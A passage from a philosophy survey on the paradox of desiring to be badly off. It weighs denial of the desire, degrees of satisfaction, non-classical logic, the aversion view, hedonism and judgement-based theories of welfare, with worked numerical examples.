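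But this excludes only people who want to be badly off reluctantly. Heathwood explicitly counts second-order desires, moral desires and desires about one's whole life, as long as the person is attracted to what they want. Someone who relished the prospect of being badly off would still face the contradiction. Jeff might too, if he cared warmly about justice rather than merely thinking he ought to.

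In *A Simple Solution to the Scope Problem*, Barrett (2025) proposes that something is good for us only if we want it for our own sake. The proposal addresses a different problem: we want many things that seem to have nothing to do with our welfare, such as a cure for a stranger we once met on a train. According to Barrett, a desire has a subject, a desired state of affairs, a strength, and a "target", meaning whoever the subject wants it for. A father can want his daughter to win an award for her sake or for his own, and her winning benefits him only in the second case.

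Barrett does not discuss the desire to be badly off, but the proposal handles Jeff's case better than Bradley's other opponents do. Jeff presumably wants justice, and wants his life to go badly, for the sake of his victims or for nobody's sake in particular. Neither desire counts, so the contradiction does not return when we trace his desire for a bad life back to his desire for justice. The case of A and B also produces no contradiction if A wants B to do well purely for B's sake.

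Barrett's theory does not rule out wanting to be badly off for one's *own* sake, odd as that sounds. Wanting something for a person's sake does not require believing that it will raise their welfare. In one of Barrett's examples, a parent wants a debauched but very contented adult child to become virtuous, for the child's sake, even if this makes the child worse off. Someone could take a similar attitude to himself and think that a life that went badly would have more dignity. Barrett might classify this as a worthless desire, like wanting to have exactly 92 friends, but he leaves the treatment of such desires to other theories. The two-person case can also return if A is still in love with B and wants B to do well partly for A's own sake, while B wants A to suffer because seeing it would please B.

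Even a restriction with no such exceptions would help only with welfare. Mira is content if all her desires are satisfied, including any that do her no good. We could redefine contentment to ignore some of her desires, but then she could be "content" without having everything she wants, and her question was about having everything she wants. To resolve her case in this way, we have to deny that she has the desire.

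### Can the desire be missing?

Skow tests this view with the example of a man in a bar who is full of self-loathing and knows some philosophy. The man understands what theories of welfare are about, but he has no idea which is correct or how to lower his own welfare. Still, he is sure that he wants his welfare to be below zero right now, and not as a punishment for anything he has done. Skow finds it hard to deny that the man wants this.

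The man's certainty proves no more than that of the hypnotist's customer. But it is hard to find another desire that he might have instead. He does not want to be ignorant, because he doesn't believe that knowledge makes people better off. He doesn't particularly want his first-order desires to be frustrated either, because he doesn't know whether that would make him worse off. The desire he says he has is the only one that seems to fit.

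There is a further problem with saying that people can want to be badly off except when this would lead to a contradiction. The man whose desire for peanuts weakens as he eats them can want to be badly off until that desire becomes weaker than his desire to be badly off. He must then stop wanting to be badly off and want something else instead, even though, as far as he can tell, only his appetite has changed.

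Mira would be in a similar position with her warm beer. Nothing stops the waiter from bringing her a cold one, so her desire to be discontented must disappear when he does. If she is looking the other way, she loses a desire because of something she hasn't noticed.

Skow suggests that desire theorists who find this troubling should say that nobody can *ever* want to be badly off. That is simpler, but in replying to Kraut's example of the guilty man in the miserable job, Heathwood assumes that the man wants to be badly off. If nobody can have that desire, Heathwood's reply describes an impossible case.

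Jerzak presents a similar choice about Mal and Ben. We can say that nobody ever has desires like theirs, or that each desire is possible but the two cannot exist together.

Jerzak considers two theories of what thoughts are to argue against the claim that such desires never exist. Some philosophers hold that having a belief or desire means standing in a certain relation to a sentence in a mental language. Mal can clearly *believe* that Ben will get what he most wants, so her mental language must contain a sentence for it. It would be strange if she could believe that sentence or its negation but could not desire either.

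The other theory, Stalnaker's, ties desires to action, and the argument that no one can have this desire depended on it. Suppose Mal swats away whatever Ben reaches for and destroys his job applications. Today he wants ice cream, and she keeps it from him. If he had wanted macaroons, she would have kept those from him instead. Jerzak argues that to predict what she would do, we have to say that she wants Ben not to get whatever he most wants, rather than just that she wants him not to have ice cream.

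Someone who denies that anyone can have this desire could reply that Mal wants only Ben's *first-order* desires, those that aren't about desires, to be frustrated. Mal would then behave the same way about food and jobs. But suppose Ben's strongest desire is that his sister get whatever she most wants, and Mal sabotages that too. The desire we attribute to Mal then has to cover some of Ben's desires about other people's desires. If we keep extending it to match what Mal does, it will soon cover everything except the cases that would produce a contradiction, and our only reason for excluding those cases will be that they would produce one.

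The remaining claim is that the two desires cannot exist together. Jerzak supposes that Ben at first most wants someone called Monika to get a job, while Mal most wants Ben not to get what he most wants. There is no problem with their having these desires. Then Ben forgets about Monika, thinks fondly of Mal, and comes to want above all that she get what *she* most wants. If the two desires cannot exist together, either Mal immediately loses hers, although nothing about her has changed, or something prevents Ben from forming his. Yet he could easily have formed it if Mal had most wanted a glass of wine.

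Many philosophers, including Jerzak, accept that what we think can depend on things outside us. In an example from Hilary Putnam, people on a distant planet call a different substance "water", so their thoughts are about that substance, while ours are about H₂O. This difference has a good explanation, since we have never come into contact with their substance. Tyler Burge similarly argued that what a patient means by "arthritis" depends partly on what doctors mean, because patients defer to them. Nothing similar would explain why Mal has lost her desire. She knows Ben, and she understands what it is to want something and to get it. The only reason to think she has lost the desire is that keeping it would lead to a contradiction, and Jerzak would rather give up part of classical logic than accept that she has lost it.

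### What the denial costs

The reasoning behind this view also rules out some beliefs. Bradley points out that a paradox can arise when someone believes that most of their beliefs are false. Suppose a woman believes this and has ten other beliefs, five true and five false. If this belief is true, six of her eleven beliefs are true, so it is false. If it is false, six are false, so it is true. By the reasoning we applied to desire, she cannot have this belief. But she could have it if six of the other ten were false, so whether she can have it might depend on whether she is right about something unrelated, such as the capital of Australia.

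A desire theorist who takes this view also faces the problem Bradley identified, because they must deny that someone with a mediocre life can want it to go badly. Bradley thinks that accepting this may be the best a desire theorist can do. He credits the strategy of calling the desire impossible to Richard Chappell, who imagined Nasty Adolf.

Bradley sketches how someone might argue for accepting this view. Robert Nozick imagined an "experience machine" that could give you any experiences you liked. Many people think that a life spent on it would not be especially good, however pleasant, but simple hedonism implies that it would be. Theories that take account of what happens outside a person's mind, like the desire-satisfaction theory, can avoid this result, but these are the theories that face the paradox. If being right about the machine matters enough, we might keep such a theory and accept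 that some people cannot want what they seem to want. Bradley does not say whether we should, since that depends on all the other arguments for and against each theory.

Skow is less sure that limiting what people can want counts against a theory of welfare. He doubts that we can settle which desires are possible without relying on some philosophical view. He still prefers to allow that the man in the bar has his desire, but his own solution implies that nobody can have a "sharp cut-off" desire to be badly off, which would be completely satisfied at any welfare level below zero and not satisfied at all otherwise. Skow accepts this implication because he doubts that we can tell by reflection exactly what would satisfy our desires.

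## The view that satisfaction must be counted differently

Suppose the man in the bar is right that he wants his welfare to be below zero. His desire leads to a contradiction only if we assume that it is either completely satisfied or completely frustrated, that classical logic applies to it, and that frustrating it would make him worse off. Philosophers have questioned all three assumptions. If one of them is false, he may be able to have this desire without refuting the desire-satisfaction theory.

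### Degrees of satisfaction

Skow gives up the first assumption. Suppose a runner wants to finish a marathon in three hours but takes a minute longer. Skow suspects that her desire is still satisfied to some degree. He measures satisfaction on a scale from −1 (complete frustration) to 1 (complete satisfaction). A desire's effect on welfare is its intensity multiplied by this degree. A desire of intensity 10 therefore adds 5 to a person's welfare if satisfied to degree 0.5, and subtracts 5 if the degree is −0.5.

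The degree to which a desire to be badly off is satisfied should depend on how badly off the person is. Skow starts with the simplest version, in which nobody's welfare at a given moment can be lower than −*M* or higher than *M*. At a welfare of *W*, the degree of satisfaction is −*W*/*M*, which falls in a straight line from complete satisfaction at −*M* to complete frustration at *M*.

The person's welfare is the balance of their other desires, *b*, plus whatever the desire to be badly off contributes. If that desire has intensity *d*, then

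*W* = *b* − *dW*/*M*

Collecting the terms that contain *W* gives

*W* = *bM*/(*M* + *d*)

In the example Skow shares with Heathwood, *b* is −6 and *d* is 10. Skow leaves *M* open, but if it is 20, the person's welfare is −120/30, or −4. His desire to be badly off is then satisfied to degree 0.2, which adds 2 to the −6 from his other desires. He is still badly off at −4, but a little less so than he would be without that desire.

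A happy reasoner loses a little welfare instead. If *b* is 20, *d* is 10 and *M* is 40, her welfare is 800/50 = 16. Her desire to be badly off is satisfied to degree −0.4, which lowers her welfare by 4. The reduction would be 10 if desires could only be completely satisfied or completely frustrated.

In this version, *W* has the same sign as *b* whenever *b* is nonzero. Wanting to be badly off brings a person's welfare closer to zero but never past it, so the contradiction, which requires welfare to cross zero, does not arise.

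### Why a sharp cut-off brings the paradox back

Skow's solution requires only that the degree of satisfaction change continuously as welfare changes. It doesn't require the limits on welfare or the straight line, which he does not think is plausible.

To see why, we can guess the same person's welfare, work out how far his desire to be badly off would be satisfied at that level, and use that to calculate his welfare. If the guess is very low, the desire is completely satisfied and the result is 4, which is higher than the guess. If the guess is very high, the desire is completely frustrated and the result is −16, which is lower than the guess. As we raise the guess, the result falls without any jumps, so at some point the two must be equal, and that value is his welfare. There is only one such point because the result never rises as the guess rises.

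Now suppose the desire has a sharp cut-off, so that it is completely satisfied at any level below zero and completely frustrated at zero or above. The calculation then gives 4 for every guess below zero and −16 for every other guess. The result never matches the guess, so the contradiction returns.

Desires that nearly have a sharp cut-off are also awkward for Skow, although he does not discuss them. Suppose the degree of satisfaction falls from 1 to −1 as welfare rises from −0.1 to 0.1. When *b* is −6, the person's welfare is about −0.06. If his fortunes improved enough to raise *b* to 6, his welfare would rise only to about 0.06. There is no contradiction, but it is hard to believe that such an improvement would do him so little good.

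Skow replies that nobody can have such a desire. He imagines someone who disagrees because they remember bad moods in which learning that their welfare was zero or higher would not have satisfied them at all, and learning that it was below zero would have satisfied them completely. Skow responds that this person is confusing the satisfaction of a desire with a feeling. We cannot tell how far the desire is satisfied from how satisfied they would feel on hearing the news.

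This shows that people can be wrong about whether they have a desire with a sharp cut-off, but it doesn't explain why they could never have one. If the man in the bar adds that a near miss would be worth nothing to him, Skow has to deny that the man wants what he says he wants. This is the same kind of denial that Skow set out to avoid, though a smaller one.

Skow also doesn't say what determines how far a desire is satisfied. In the all-or-nothing theory, whether a desire is satisfied depends only on what the person wants. In Skow's theory, a time of 3:10 might count in favour of one runner and against another, even if both want to finish in three hours. He considers tying the degree of satisfaction to a degree of truth, but he doesn't believe that truth comes in degrees. Also, a runner who took 3:01 may have her desire partly satisfied, but it is simply false that she finished in three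 hours.

For readers who insist that desires are either satisfied or not, Skow outlines an alternative in which welfare depends on how close a person's desires are to being satisfied. The result depends on how we measure closeness. Suppose that a satisfied desire counts in full, and that the contribution of the desire to be badly off falls steadily from 10 at a welfare of zero to −10 at a welfare of 20. The person whose other desires contribute −6 then has a welfare of 2, because his desire to be badly off, though frustrated, is close enough to being satisfied to add 8. This is consistent but peculiar, since he is well off only because he came close to being badly off.

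Degrees of satisfaction help less with the opposite desire. Epimenides' twin, who went without an apple and wanted his life to go well, could have a welfare of either 5 or −15. With Skow's straight line and an *M* of 20, only a welfare of −10 is consistent. But suppose the twin's desire is completely satisfied at a welfare of 4 and completely frustrated at −4, with a straight line in between. Then 5, −15 and 3⅓ are all consistent. Skow is content to leave such cases open and suggests that there may be no fact about how well off such a person is. He adds that anyone who judges the value of a whole world partly by people's welfare would need a definite figure.

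Mira's original puzzle is harder for this approach. Skow suspects that a desire can be partly satisfied when its object comes in degrees, as marathon times and welfare do. Contentment does not seem to come in degrees. We could say that Mira is content to the degree that her least satisfied desire is satisfied. Her desire to be discontented would then be satisfied to degree zero, and she would be halfway between contentment and its opposite. But she could instead want not to be *completely* content. If that desire is completely satisfied, so are all her desires, and she is completely content. If it is satisfied to any lesser degree, she is not completely content, so the desire is completely satisfied. Having everything one wants is also a familiar idea with a sharp boundary, whereas few people ever think about whether their welfare is exactly zero.

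### Neither satisfied nor unsatisfied

Some philosophers have tried to solve the liar paradox by saying that the liar sentence is true to degree one half. Skow mentions this as a model for his own solution, though he notes that it is no longer popular. Jerzak borrows a different treatment of the liar from Hartry Field. On this view, it is *indeterminate* whether Mal, who wants Ben not to get what he most wants, gets what she wants. The claim that she gets it is neither true nor false, and the same goes for the claim that she doesn't.

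In classical logic, every claim is either true or false. This principle, called bivalence, supports a common form of proof in which we assume a claim, derive a contradiction and conclude that the claim is false. We can't draw that conclusion if the claim might be indeterminate, because showing that it isn't true would no longer be enough to show that it is false.

We can apply this to Mira, who has her beer, her peanuts and her warm weather and wants to be discontented. If we assume that she is content, we can show that she is discontented, which is a contradiction. The classical reasoner concludes that she is not content, and then derives a contradiction from that too. Jerzak would reject the conclusion that she is not content. If it is indeterminate whether she is content, we should expect both assumptions to lead to a contradiction.

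Jerzak also gives up the rule of classical logic that when we can derive B by assuming A, we may conclude "if A, then B". He can still accept that Mal gets what she wants if and only if Ben does not, but to say so he needs a more complicated kind of "if", which works like the ordinary one whenever nothing is indeterminate.

This solution lets people keep their desires. When the waiter replaces Mira's warm beer with a cold one, she still wants to be discontented, but her desire changes from satisfied to indeterminate. She may not notice the change, which is unsurprising because events we know nothing about satisfy and frustrate our desires all the time.

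Jerzak thinks the case of Mal and Ben also matters for the liar paradox, which many philosophers treat as a problem about language, caused by the unusual power of the word "true". Mal and Ben don't need a language to have their desires. Jerzak tentatively suggests that they could be two cats, one malicious and the other benevolent. So a philosopher who keeps classical logic by restricting the rules for "true" still has to restrict the rules for desire. Jerzak's change to logic deals with both paradoxes.

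He illustrates the difference between the two sets of rules with an example about wine. If the word "beer" had meant what "red wine" means, the sentence "Beer is red" would have been true. But someone who wants red wine would not have wanted a beer instead. Changing the meaning of a word can change which sentences are true, but it doesn't usually change what would satisfy us.

### Weakening the link between a desire and its satisfaction

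We can keep both classical logic and the desire by denying that a desire is satisfied whenever what is desired is the case. Pruss lists the claim that it is always satisfied then among the paradox's assumptions, and the poisoned beer case gives some reason to doubt that claim.

Farokhi Kakesh (2023), in *Desire satisfaction and its discontents*, defends the link against two objections. One is that it ignores the particular way a person wanted the desire to be satisfied. The other concerns desires that depend on their own persistence, such as a wish to go swimming tonight provided one still feels like it then. Shaw (2019), in *Desire and Satisfaction*, argues that satisfaction covers several distinct concepts, and that separating them removes a difficulty about such desires.

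Jerzak argues that weakening the link would only bring the paradox back in another form. We can restate the paradox using related ideas, such as what Mal *seems* to want or whether a desire seems to be satisfied. The weaker these ideas are, the harder it is to explain why the link should fail for them, but the same proof still leads to a contradiction.

Suppose a philosopher says that Mira's desire to be discontented can come true without her *really* getting what she wanted. We can then call a desire "met" if its object obtains, whether or not the person really gets what they wanted. Now suppose Mira wants at least one of her desires not to be met. Her desires for beer, peanuts and warm weather are all met, so the new desire is met exactly when it is not. This contradiction doesn't depend on what counts as really getting something. If Shaw is right that there are several concepts of satisfaction,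 the paradox needs only one on which a desire is satisfied exactly when its object obtains.

### Objections to the non-classical solution

A few web searches found no published reply to Jerzak's solution. The closest is an earlier objection by Bradley, who argues that we can't simply take the best solution to the liar and apply it to welfare. On one view, for example, the liar sentence implicitly asserts its own truth as well as its falsity, so it contradicts itself and is merely false. To adapt this to Epimenides, we would have to say that his desire for a bad life includes a desire for a good one, which is very hard to believe.

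Bradley also thinks the two cases differ in kind, because something is obviously wrong with the liar sentence, but nothing seems wrong with the claim that someone's life is going badly, or with wanting it to be true. This is a weaker objection to Jerzak, who doesn't say anything is wrong with what Mal and Ben want. He compares their desires to a pair of sentences, "The sentence just below this one isn't true" and "The sentence just above this one is true." Either sentence would be unproblematic if it were paired with an ordinary one.

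But Bradley's concern about the theory of welfare remains. Unlike a hedonist, a desire theorist who adopts Jerzak's logic has to say that there is no fact about whether Epimenides' life is going badly, however much we know about him. His level of welfare must be indeterminate too. If his indeterminate desire to be badly off didn't count, the missing apple would leave him with a welfare of −5. But −5 is below zero, so that desire would be satisfied and would have to count after all.

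The word "determinately" raises a similar problem. Suppose Mira wants not to be determinately content. If it is indeterminate whether she gets this, she seems not to be determinately content, so she has what she wanted. Field's theory of truth allows it to be indeterminate whether a sentence is determinately true, and a defender of Jerzak could likewise say that it is indeterminate whether Mira is determinately content. They would then have to leave open even whether there is a fact about her contentment.

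Another option is to accept the contradiction. Some logicians think contradictions can be true, so a life could be both good and not good in the same respect. Jerzak thinks such a solution is possible but prefers his own. Bradley declines to discuss it, remarking that "Australian-rules logicians need not read on".

### Being averse to something

The third assumption was that frustrating a desire makes a person worse off. Several philosophers have recently rejected it in favour of the Aversion View, for reasons unrelated to the paradox.

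Kelley, in *What Should the Desire Theorist Say About Ill-Being?*, describes Jason, who has always wanted to be an architect but has no talent for it. His failure seems bad for him if it distresses him. But suppose he still wants to be an architect and is entirely at peace with never becoming one. He has missed something that would have been good for him, but it is harder to see how he has been harmed. Many people accept the desire theory because they think nothing can be good for us if we are indifferent to it. Kelley argues that they should also accept that nothing can be bad for us if it doesn't bother us.

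In *Attraction, Aversion, and Asymmetrical Desires*, Pallies (2022) compares two of his own desires. He is strongly averse to being covered in ants but takes no particular delight in being free of them. He would love to be interviewed on television but doesn't much mind that he probably never will be. Compared with not caring either way, being covered in ants would be very bad for him and being interviewed would be very good, but being free of ants is hardly good and not being interviewed is hardly bad. A theory cannot explain both cases if it gives each desire a single strength that determines both the benefit of satisfying it and the harm of frustrating it.

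Heathwood also ends up tentatively favouring this view. He imagines a train passenger who hears a rumour of free beer and hopes it is true, but isn't at all disappointed when it turns out to be false. At first it seems worse to want a beer and not get one than to have no interest in beer, which suggests that frustration is bad in itself. Heathwood then considers his dislike of feeling the label in his shirt. When he can't feel it, he is no better off than someone who wouldn't have minded it. If avoiding what we dislike is not good in itself, perhaps missing what we would like is not bad in itself either.

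None of these papers calculates the effect on the paradox. Some contradictory cases remain, as the example of Epimenides' toothache showed. Let *b* now be the total intensity of the person's other satisfied desires, minus the total intensity of their aversions to things that are the case. Their welfare is *b* + *d* if the desire to be badly off is satisfied, and *b* if it is frustrated. So a contradiction arises only if *b* is at least −*d* and below zero, which is half the original range. Anyone whose *b* is zero or above can want to be badly off without contradiction, however strong the desire.

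The table gives the person's welfare on three views when the desire to be badly off has intensity 10. The column for degrees uses Skow's straight line with an *M* of 40.

| *b* | Frustration is bad | Satisfaction has degrees (Skow) | Only what we are averse to is bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| −30 | −20 | −24 | −20 |
| −6 | Contradiction | −4.8 | Contradiction |
| 0 | Contradiction | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | Contradiction | 7.2 | 9 |
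| 20 | 10 | 16 | 20 |

A happy reasoner does best in the last column, where wanting to be badly off doesn't lower her welfare. But that column applies only if she is not also *averse* to doing well. The man in the bar, who is full of self-loathing, may well have such an aversion. Suppose someone is averse, with intensity *a*, to having a welfare of zero or more. If their welfare is zero or more, this aversion lowers it by *a*. The contradiction then arises whenever *b* is at least −*d* and below *a*. If the aversion is as strong as the desire, this range is the same as the original one.

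When the contradiction arises therefore depends on how the person feels about the alternative. If they think of being badly off as Pallies thinks of being on television, as a pleasant daydream they don't mind missing, the contradiction arises mainly in lives that are already going badly (with a *d* of 5 and an *a* of 1). If they dread doing well as Pallies dreads the ants, it arises mainly in lives that would otherwise be going well (with a *d* of 1 and an *a* of 5). The second attitude seems more likely in a person who hates themselves.

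The escape also depends on a real difference between wanting something and being averse to its absence. Heathwood argues that there is no difference if both attitudes are only dispositions to act. Anyone disposed to make themselves badly off is also disposed to stop themselves from doing well, so *a* always equals *d* and the escape fails. But Heathwood counts only desires for things that genuinely attract us, and he treats aversion as a separate attitude. He imagines a simple animal that dislikes a taste but cannot think of the taste being absent, so it is averse to the taste without wanting its absence. Kelley adds that the two attitudes lead to different reactions. If you want Adam to be on time, you are delighted when he is, but if you are averse to his being late, you are relieved. *Attraction, Aversion, and Meaning in Life* also defends the distinction, which some philosophers doubt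 is psychologically real.

The view does not help with contentment as defined here, because Mira is discontented if any of her desires is frustrated, whether or not the frustration is bad for her. We could instead define her as content when nothing she is averse to is the case. She could then want to be discontented and yet be content, without contradiction. But the paradox would return if she were averse to being content and nothing else she was averse to was the case, because she would then be content exactly when she was not.

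Fanciullo, in *Desire, Aversion, and Welfare*, raises a more general objection. A day spent feeling nothing but disappointment seems worse for a person than a day spent staring at a wall and feeling nothing. If things are bad for us only when we are averse to them, the disappointment must be bad because the person is averse to feeling it. But according to Fanciullo, we feel anxious when we believe we are getting something we are averse to, and ordinary disappointment over a missed pizza doesn't come with anxiety. The anxiety would also be bad for the person, so it would require a further aversion, which would produce more anxiety, and so on.

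Defenders of the Aversion View could question whether every aversion produces anxiety. Someone averse to an itch may just be annoyed by it. But if Fanciullo is right that disappointment is bad for us whether or not we are averse to it, then how our lives feel to us matters, not only whether we get what we want and avoid what we don't.

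## The view that happiness is not getting what one wants

The responses so far all change who can have desires, which desires count, or what it takes to satisfy them. Hedonists can leave all of this as it is. If welfare is pleasure minus pain, the man in the bar can want to be badly off, and he either gets his wish or doesn't. The contradiction arose only because we assumed that his welfare depends on whether he gets what he wants.

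Suppose he has had 12 units of pain this evening and 5 of pleasure. Simple hedonism counts pleasures and pains in full, whatever they are about, so his welfare is −7 and his desire to be badly off is satisfied. With 5 units of pain and 12 of pleasure, his welfare would be 7 and his desire would be frustrated. The desire itself isn't part of either sum. Mira can likewise feel perfectly happy while wanting not to be. Her desire is then frustrated, but on this view that alone does not make her less happy.

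Someone can take pleasure in being badly off. Suppose a man has 10 units of pain and takes 4 units of pleasure in the thought that he has more pain than pleasure. His welfare is −6, and the thought is true. If he takes 12 units of pleasure in it instead, his welfare is 2, and his pleasure has made the thought false. Bradley calls cases like this odd but not paradoxical. The pleasure is based on a mistake, but a simple hedonist still counts all 12 units of it.

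Hedonism does not remove the contradiction about Mira's contentment, which does not depend on any theory of welfare.

### Theories that reward being right

Many people dislike the idea that a pleasure based on a mistake counts in full. Suppose a businessman is delighted that people like him, when in fact they hate him. His life seems to be going less well than it would if they liked him. Fred Feldman formulated a version of hedonism that implies this, because it counts a pleasure as worth more if it is taken in something true.

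Bradley shows that this change brings the paradox back. To make the theory precise, he supposes that pleasures taken in truths count double. Epimenides now has only two experiences that matter: a pain worth −15 and a pleasure of degree 10, which he takes in the proposition that his life is bad overall.

- Suppose his life is bad. His pleasure is then taken in a truth, so it counts for 20. His life has a value of +5, so it is good.
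- Suppose his life is good. His pleasure is then taken in a falsehood, so it counts for only 10. His life has a value of −5, so it is bad.

This example involves no desire. Heathwood's reply that such cases are "everyone's paradoxes" does not help here either, because what Epimenides enjoys is paradoxical only if pleasures get a bonus for being true. Bradley notes that the reply would work if someone were instead pleased that most of their pleasures are false. If their other pleasures are evenly split between true and false, this one is true exactly when it is false, whatever we think pleasures are worth.

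Optimists face the opposite problem. If Epimenides had the same pain but took pleasure in his life being *good*, his life could consistently have a value of +5 or −5, and nothing would determine which.

The paradox also affects theories on which knowledge or true belief is good for us. Bradley points out that it arises even if true belief is only part of welfare, and nobody thinks it is the whole. He gives no figures, but suppose a woman believes her life is going badly. Being right about this would add 10 to the value of her life, being wrong would add nothing, and the rest of her life comes to −5. If she is right, her life has a value of +5, so it is going well and she is wrong. If she is wrong, it has a value of −5, so it is going badly and she is right.

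This version is harder to dismiss than the original because many people believe that they have a bad life, whereas we might doubt that anyone really wants one for its own sake. A defender of true belief who denied that this woman could have her belief would be denying that someone could have a very ordinary belief.

Two of the restrictions that philosophers have tried for desires also work poorly for beliefs. The first counts only desires for things worth wanting. The equivalent is to count only beliefs in things worth believing, but a claim is worth believing at least partly because it is true, so the same contradiction arises about whether the woman's belief is worth having. The second ignores desires about one's own desires or welfare. Ignoring beliefs about one's own beliefs or welfare would exclude self-knowledge, which Bradley thinks is just the sort of thing a defender of true belief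 should value.

Theories that count achievements are affected as well, since someone could make it their project to have a bad life.

### What the affected theories have in common

Bradley calls these theories *correspondence theories*. On each, how well a person's life goes depends on their attitudes to certain states of affairs and on whether those states of affairs obtain. The attitude can be wanting, enjoying or believing.

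Bradley does not give a general condition for the contradiction, but one can be derived. Take any attitude to the claim that one's own life is going badly, meaning that its value is below zero. Let *t* be what the attitude adds to the person's welfare if the claim is true, *f* what it adds if the claim is false, and *b* the value of everything else in their life. The claim can consistently be true only if *b* + *t* is below zero, and false only if *b* + *f* is zero or more. So there is a contradiction whenever *b* is at least −*t* and below −*f*.

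| Theory and attitude | *t* | *f* | Values of *b* that give a contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desire satisfaction: a desire of intensity 10 | 10 | −10 | From −10 up to 10 |
| Truth-adjusted hedonism: a pleasure of degree 10 | 20 | 10 | From −20 up to −10 |
| True belief: a belief worth 10 if true | 10 | 0 | From −10 up to 0 |
| Simple hedonism: a pleasure of degree 10 | 10 | 10 | None |

Each range excludes its upper limit. The width of the range is *t* − *f*, the difference that truth makes to the value of the attitude. If truth added only a tenth to the value of a pleasure, the second range would shrink to −11 up to −10. The range disappears only when truth makes no difference, as in simple hedonism.

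We could extend Skow's solution for desires to these theories. Someone who believes that their welfare is below zero when it is actually 0.1 is only slightly wrong. If the value of the belief fell gradually as the person's welfare rose, there would be a single consistent level of welfare, for the same reason as before. A theorist would have to accept that being nearly right is worth almost as much as being right, which seems fairly plausible for beliefs about how well one's life is going.

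### Judging what is good for oneself

Some philosophers, including Dale Dorsey, think that a person's welfare depends on what they judge to be good for them, rather than on what they want. Davies explains how this avoids Bradley's original case. Suppose Epimenides judges that an apple would be good for him, and that it would be good for him, in itself, if his life went badly for him. The second judgement is incoherent, because he treats the fact that something is bad for him as what makes it good for him. Dorsey's theory counts only coherent judgements, so only the apple matters. Epimenides doesn't get the apple, so his life goes badly.

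Davies then describes a case that is still a problem for this theory. Pythagoras has made many judgements about what is good for him. Exactly nine of them are satisfied, meaning that he gets what he judges to be good, and the value of his life so far is neutral. He has one more judgement, that having fewer than ten of these judgements satisfied would be good for him. Davies calls this judgement Ten.

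If Ten is satisfied, it is the tenth satisfied judgement, so it is frustrated. If it is frustrated, only nine are satisfied, so it is satisfied. Since his life is otherwise neutral, the theory does not determine whether it went well or badly. There would be no problem if eight of his other judgements were satisfied, because Ten would then bring the total to nine. If ten or more of the others were satisfied, Ten would be frustrated.

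Pythagoras keeps his stamp collection small and won't rent a house numbered above ten. This is odd, but people do attach importance to particular numbers. Davies adds that the problem arises for desires, preferences and goals as well as judgements. Pythagoras might, for example, desire that fewer than ten of his desires be satisfied, or have the goal of achieving fewer than ten of his goals.

Dorsey might reply that Ten is incoherent too. His example is someone who thinks that eating dishes from Julia Child's recipes is good for her and that eating French food is bad for her. Child's recipes are French, so this person values and disvalues the same thing under two descriptions, and has to give up one of her judgements. Davies thinks Pythagoras is more like a customer who judges that two cakes would each be good for him but can afford only one. The customer's judgements are coherent, and with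 more money he could satisfy both. Similarly, Pythagoras could have satisfied Ten if one of his other judgements had been frustrated.

The comparison is imperfect because the customer can at least say which cake he failed to get. Davies considers the objection that a judgement is incoherent in any circumstances where it defeats itself. He replies that Dorsey uses coherence to find out what people really value. Pythagoras really values staying below ten and has merely been unlucky.

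A stricter theory could ignore any values that a person cannot in fact fulfil together. Davies discusses this as one possible reading of Valerie Tiberius's theory that a person's life goes well if it fulfils their appropriate values. But then someone who wants to be both a chef and an accountant, and can't be both, would lose nothing by giving up accountancy. We do lose something when we choose one career over another, which is partly why the choice is hard.

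Requiring Pythagoras to think carefully about the facts would not help. Perhaps he first avoided the number ten because he believed it was unlucky. If that were still his reason, learning the truth would change his mind. But after years of avoiding ten, he now values staying below it for its own sake, and no fact about luck will change that. Dorsey can't say that exceeding ten just isn't bad for anyone, because on his theory whether it is bad for Pythagoras depends on Pythagoras's own values.

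Judgement theories still do better here than desire theories. Bradley objected that desire theories make the apparently harmless wish for a bad life paradoxical. Davies points out that even a hedonist who thought the answer had nothing to do with welfare would be puzzled about whether Ten is satisfied. So judgement theorists can use Heathwood's reply that everyone faces the puzzle. They still have to say how well Pythagoras's life went, which a hedonist can do by adding up its pleasures and pains.

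### Preferences that depend on the outcome

Theories that base welfare on what people want also face problems that don't involve self-reference. Bykvist (2010), in *Can Unstable Preferences Provide a Stable Standard of Well-Being?*, considers someone deciding whether to marry who will prefer being unmarried if they marry and being married if they don't. Bykvist argues that cases like this threaten to make two claims inconsistent. One is that what is good for you depends on your desires. The other is that if one life is better for you than another, you must prefer it.

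The marriage example shows roughly how the two claims conflict. If either being married or being unmarried is better for this person, they must prefer it whatever they do, but they will prefer the other if they lead that life. If the two lives are equally good, the person should be indifferent between them, but never is. We could say instead that each life is worse if the person leads it, but then there is no fixed standard for comparing them.

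One might reply that "must" here only means that preferring the worse life would be irrational. The person would then be irrational whichever life they led, merely because the other life seemed better.

Bykvist's solution is that how good a life is for you depends on how you feel about it while you are leading it, not on how you would have felt about it if you had never led it. To see how this might work, suppose the person has the following attitudes (the figures are invented).

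| | Their rating of married life | Their rating of unmarried life |
|---|---|---|
| If they marry | 6 | 8 |
| If they stay unmarried | 5 | 3 |

Only the ratings they would give each life while leading it count, which are 6 for marriage and 3 for staying unmarried. Marriage is therefore better for them, even though they would spend it wishing they were single. Bykvist accepts that the better of two lives need not be the one you would prefer while living it. This means giving up the claim that you must prefer what is better for you.

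Mira may be in a similar position. Whether she is happy or unhappy, she would rather be the other. If Bykvist is right, we should judge which life is better for her by how she feels about each life while living it, not by either of these preferences. A hedonist would similarly ask how much pleasure each life contains. But Bykvist's solution does not help Epimenides, because his desire for a bad life is about the life he is actually leading.

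### A logic of happiness and sadness

According to a popular saying, success is getting what you want, and happiness is wanting what you get. In *If You're Happy, Then You Know It*, Azimipour and Naumov (2021) turn the second half of this saying into a formal logic. They use a set of possible worlds and each person's preferences among them to define what it is to be happy or sad *about* something, rather than how happy a person is overall.

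A person is happy about something if three conditions hold:

- They know that it is true. In the logic, this means that it is true in every world that they cannot tell apart from the actual one.
- They prefer every world in which it is true to every world in which it is false.
- It is false in at least one world. Nobody can be happy that 2 + 2 = 4.

The definition of being sad about something is the same, except that the person prefers every world in which it is false to every world in which it is true.

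In the paper's main example, whether someone is happy depends partly on what they know. Sanaz posts a gift to Pavel, who sends a thank-you note if he receives it. Either item may get lost. Pavel is happy about receiving the gift whenever it arrives. Sanaz is happy that he received it only if she gets his note, because otherwise she doesn't know that he did. Pavel can never be happy that Sanaz is happy, because he doesn't know whether his note arrived.

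The condition on preferences is demanding. In another example, Sanaz, Pavel and Omar each have a lottery ticket, and one of the three tickets wins. If Sanaz wins, she is happy that she won, but not that Pavel lost, because Pavel would also have lost if Omar had won, and she doesn't prefer Omar's winning to Pavel's.
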